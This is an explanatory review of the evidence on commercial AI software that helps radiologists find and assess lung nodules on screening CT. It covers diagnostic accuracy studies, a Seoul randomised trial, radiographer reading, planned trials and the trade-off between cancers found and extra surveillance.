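Geppert and colleagues looked for studies of commercial deep-learning software that finds and measures nodules on screening CT scans. Their search, which ended in March 2023, produced 11 studies of six products, with 19,770 people. Seven compared trained radiologists with and without the software. The table shows how many percentage points the software changed their results by.

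| What readers had to identify | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules that need action | 5 to 20 higher | 3 to 7 lower |
| Cancers | 3 to 15 higher | 6 to 8 lower |

Radiologists could have produced the same pattern without software by lowering their threshold for calling a scan positive. To show that software improves their judgment, a study has to find a larger rise in sensitivity than a lower threshold alone would produce, and the review couldn't establish this.

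Geppert and colleagues rated all 11 studies at high risk of bias. Six used scan sets with an unusually high share of nodules, most took place in a laboratory setting, and several had weak reference standards. In some, the radiologists who read with software were not the same ones who read without it.

The largest gain in the table, 20 points, comes from the Moscow study by Lancaster and colleagues, which shows the problem with comparing different readers. Three of its five radiologists read with Coreline's software, and the other two used different measuring software. One of those two wrongly called 22 nodules too small and the other 35, so their sensitivities differed by about 16 points even though they worked under the same conditions. Much of the 20-point gain could therefore reflect who was in each group.

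### The projection for a million people

Geppert and colleagues also estimated how assistance could affect a million people attending screening. They assumed that 0.5% have lung cancer, the rate in NELSON, which makes 5,000 people with cancer and 995,000 without. The rise in sensitivity times 5,000 gives the extra cancers found, and the fall in specificity times 995,000 gives the extra people without cancer who would go under surveillance.

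They took the changes from two studies. One compared a Korean screening programme before and after it introduced software. The other, by Lo and colleagues, was a laboratory study with 12 general radiologists.

| | Korean programme | Lo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in sensitivity | 3 points | 15 points |
| Extra cancers found | 150 | 750 |
| Fall in specificity | 8 points | 6 points |
| Extra people without cancer under surveillance | 79,600 | 59,700 |
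| Extra people under surveillance per extra cancer | About 530 | About 80 |

The review's abstract gives these results as two ranges, 150 to 750 cancers and 59,700 to 79,600 people without cancer. The study with fewer extra cancers had more extra surveillance, which a reader could easily miss because the two lower figures appear together.

The numbers of extra cancers are very uncertain. The Korean programme had 1,821 participants before it introduced software. If 0.5% of them had cancer, or about nine people, detecting one more or one fewer would change sensitivity by 11 percentage points. The true effect could be a large gain, no change or a loss. Lo and colleagues' result has different weaknesses. Their radiologists first read every scan without software, and sensitivity was the share of nodules found rather than of people with cancer. Finding a second malignant nodule in someone the radiologist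 would have recalled anyway therefore raises sensitivity without identifying another person with cancer.

The estimate of the fall in specificity in Korea is more precise because it is based on thousands of people without cancer, although something else in the programme may have changed at the same time. The balance between extra cancers found and extra surveillance also depends on the cancer rate. If 1% of the million people had cancer, the number of extra cancers found would double to between 300 and 1,500, while the amount of extra surveillance would hardly change.

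### Radiographers with software

If software finds the nodules, a programme might not need a radiologist to read every scan. Hall, Ruparel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The role of computer-assisted radiographer reporting in lung cancer screening programmes*. Their readers were two British radiographers, who normally take the images. Both were qualified to report chest X-rays but had never reported chest CT. After training on 50 scans, they used detection software from MeVis to read scans from a London screening study, whose radiologists had worked without such software. The analysis covered 716 scans, 158 of which needed follow-up or referral because of a nodule or suspicious lesion.

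| | Radiographer 1 | Radiographer 2 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 68.0% | 73.7% | 91.1% |
| Specificity | 92.1% | 92.7% | 97% |
| Confirmed cancers identified | 24 of 31 | 30 of 32 | |

The radiologists' specificity comes from Geppert and colleagues. The numbers of cancers differ because neither radiographer could report every scan.

The comparison favours the radiologists, because the reference standard started from their own reports. Other radiologists reviewed the nodules that only the radiographers had reported, but didn't systematically check those that only the original radiologists had reported. Some of the radiographers' misses may therefore be the radiologists' false alarms. This bias probably explains some, but not all, of the gap of 17 to 23 points.

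Hall and colleagues re-examined 40 of the nodules that at least one radiographer had missed. The software had marked 15 of the 33 that the first radiographer missed and 15 of the 25 that the second missed. The radiographers had dismissed the marked nodules because of their size or appearance, or for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. They included two cancers for one radiographer and one for the other. Perfect detection software would therefore have added marks to only about half of the missed nodules. For the rest, the radiographers needed to judge the marked nodules better.

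The study doesn't show how much the software helped, because the radiographers never read without it. Hall and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiographers without software had sensitivities of 61% to 79%, about the same range, though on different scans. They advise against using radiographers with software as the only readers, partly because the scans showed more kinds of other disease than the training could cover. They suggest testing whether radiographers could pick out abnormal scans for a radiologist to read first.

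### Why a strong program need not make a strong pair

If a radiologist and a program each find 80 of 100 cancers and their misses are unrelated, the program finds 16 of the 20 cancers the radiologist misses. Together they find 96 only if the radiologist accepts the program's marks on all 16. But the program also marks harmless nodules, which the radiologist has to distinguish from cancers. If the radiologist accepts only eight of the 16 correct marks, the pair finds 88 cancers. If the radiologist also dismisses five cancers they had correctly suspected because the program didn't mark them, the pair finds 83.

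Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, tested a Google system with radiologists in the United States and Japan. The system assigns each scan a suspicion category and circles up to three regions. Each country's study had the equivalent of six radiologists, who read every case with and without the system in a crossover design with a one-month washout. They could also see any earlier scans.

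| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| People | 330 | 297 |
| People with cancer | 124 | 17 |
| AUC, radiologists alone | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| AUC, radiologists with software | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| AUC, software alone | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Specificity without and with software | 57% and 63% | 23% and 30% |
| Sensitivity without and with software | 67.3% and 67.5% | 98% and 100% |

For the sensitivity and specificity in the table, a positive result is any that calls for action under the country's own scoring system. The American figures are low partly because the researchers chose difficult cases, such as benign nodules that had led to a biopsy.

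In the American study, the software alone had an AUC of 0.75, higher than that of the radiologists who used it. Their AUC rose by only about half as much as it would have if they had copied the software's scores. The software's advantage over the assisted radiologists is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.70 to 0.81. The evidence that assistance raised the radiologists' AUC is also modest. The P value of .02 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, and would be about .04 in the usual two-sided test.

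The Japanese radiologists were better than the software on average, yet they raised fewer false alarms when they used it (P < .001). Kiraly and colleagues think the radiologists used its advice selectively, and that the circled regions helped them judge when to trust it. A program can therefore help a stronger reader who recognises its mistakes. The gain in AUC wasn't statistically significant, and 17 cancers are too few to show whether sensitivity changed.

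The higher specificity in both countries contrasts with Geppert and colleagues' review, most likely because the software does a different job. The programs in the review find and measure nodules, so they mainly give radiologists more nodules to act on. Google's system also estimates the risk of cancer, which can lead a radiologist to judge a nodule harmless. When Kiraly and colleagues weighted their NLST cases to resemble the whole trial, specificity rose by 3.4 percentage points, from about 83% to 86%. Among the 995,000 people without cancer in Geppert and colleagues' projection, that gain would mean about 34,000 fewer under surveillance.

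A study by Median Technologies had a similar result. Voyton, Siot and colleagues report in *AI-Assistance Improving Lung Nodule Risk Assessment in Lung Cancer Screening* that 16 American radiologists assessed scans from 480 people, 160 of them with cancer. With the company's software, their specificity rose from 64.8% to 70.0% and their AUC from 0.828 to 0.843. Their risk scores also agreed more closely. In Bodard and colleagues' study, Median's software on its own had an AUC of about 0.97. The scans in that study were different and may have been easier, and the software version may have differed too. Still, a gain of 0.015 is small for radiologists using such a program.

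Other studies report larger benefits. In *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT*, Yee describes a January 2026 study in which AI assistance increased radiologists' sensitivity by 24.3% with little change in false positives.

Some of the variation may come from the radiologists' attitudes. *Evaluation of the influence of human factors towards a new AI-CADe/x system*, by Santos, Santos and colleagues, had 12 radiologists assess 240 cases with and without software, then asked for their views on the software. Five said they considered its suggestion even when it contradicted their first impression. Their performance improved by 6.25%, compared with 3.02% for the other seven. The difference was statistically significant (P = .028), but the evidence is weak because the confidence interval for the group of five extends below zero.

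### A randomised trial in Seoul

In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software assistance in everyday work by randomly assigning 911 people having a health check-up to have their scan read with or without it. According to AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*, the hospital was Seoul National University Hospital and the software was a Coreline product that finds, classifies and measures nodules. Ten thoracic radiologists read the scans and reported only nodules of at least 4 mm.

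| | Without software (464 people) | With software (447 people) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time per scan | 172 seconds | 187 seconds | .23 |
| Any nodule reported | 32.6% | 52.9% | .002 |
| Lung-RADS category 3 or 4 | 10.3% | 16.9% | .03 |
| Advice to have a follow-up scan | 7.4% | 15.3% | .04 |
| Lung cancers diagnosed | 0 | 0 | |

When radiologists used the software, positive results rose by about two thirds and recommendations for a follow-up scan doubled. The scans to be read with software were chosen randomly, so differences between the two groups of people are unlikely to explain the increases.

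None of the additional findings had proved to be cancer after a median of about seven months. That follow-up was too short to show whether any of them were cancer, because Lung-RADS recommends the repeat scan for category 3 after six months. The trial was also too small to expect many cancers. In Lee and colleagues' study at a Korean check-up centre, about 0.5% of people were diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. At that rate, the 447 people in the software group would have about two cancers in six years. The software added roughly 30 positive results, so even if both cancers were among them, about 28 would be false alarms. The proportion of false alarms could be lower in a screening programme for heavy smokers, where cancer is more common.

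The software didn't save time either. In two laboratory studies reviewed by Geppert and colleagues, it had cut reading time, from a median of 160 seconds to 86 in one and from a mean of 132 seconds to 98 in the other. The Japanese radiologists in Google's study saved 14 seconds per case. According to AuntMinnie, Hwang and colleagues suspect that the software fitted poorly into the hospital's image system, and that radiologists check its output more carefully when it affects a real patient. Radiologists in Seoul also had more nodules to report when they used it.

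### Trials that are planned or under way

The Seoul trial compared reading times and findings but not patients' health outcomes. At least three other randomised trials will measure more, although none is likely to show whether software prevents deaths from lung cancer.

The French trial Da Capo will study how software affects decisions made after a scan. Boutros and colleagues (2024) plan to enrol 2,722 volunteers and randomise those with a nodule of 6 to 30 mm. A team of specialists will classify each nodule as benign, indeterminate or malignant, and for half of those randomised, the team will also see a risk score from software trained on NLST scans. The main outcome is the time taken to reach a definite classification, and the researchers hope to shorten the median from 12 months to nine. Because the software might lead teams to faster but less accurate decisions, they will compare the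 classifications with biopsy results or two years of follow-up. They expect to finish in 2029.

In Guangzhou, China, researchers are assigning whole community health centres to read scans with or without software. TrialX's *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Performance and Healthcare Costs* lists diagnostic accuracy, efficiency and cost-effectiveness as the outcomes. The trial was recruiting in May 2026.

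A hospital in Taipei plans a trial with 1,120 people, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of AI-assisted LDCT Screening in Lung Cancer*, but had not started enrolling them in early 2026. The trial's outcomes include accuracy, efficiency, new lung cancers and deaths from lung cancer. The NLST needed more than 53,000 participants to show that screening itself reduces deaths, so a trial with 1,120 could hardly detect the smaller effect of reading the same scans with software.

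Evidence on patient outcomes is scarce for commercial products in general. Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, in *Commercially available AI products for CT-based lung cancer screening*, found 60 published studies of the 16 products cleared in Europe. A quarter examined how software affected diagnostic decisions, 7% were prospective and none reported patient outcomes. Clinics have nevertheless adopted the software, and Hall and colleagues note that England's targeted screening programme requires detection software. A new product for that programme should therefore be judged by whether it helps more than the one radiologists already use.

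Trials in other kinds of imaging have had mixed results. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using software support found more breast cancers on mammograms, with 44% fewer readings, than radiologists using standard double reading. LungIMPACT tested whether moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue speeds up lung cancer diagnosis. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays from five English hospital trusts. Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without (P = .84). Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust, that the delays came after the report, while patients waited for CT scans, clinic appointments and specialists' meetings.
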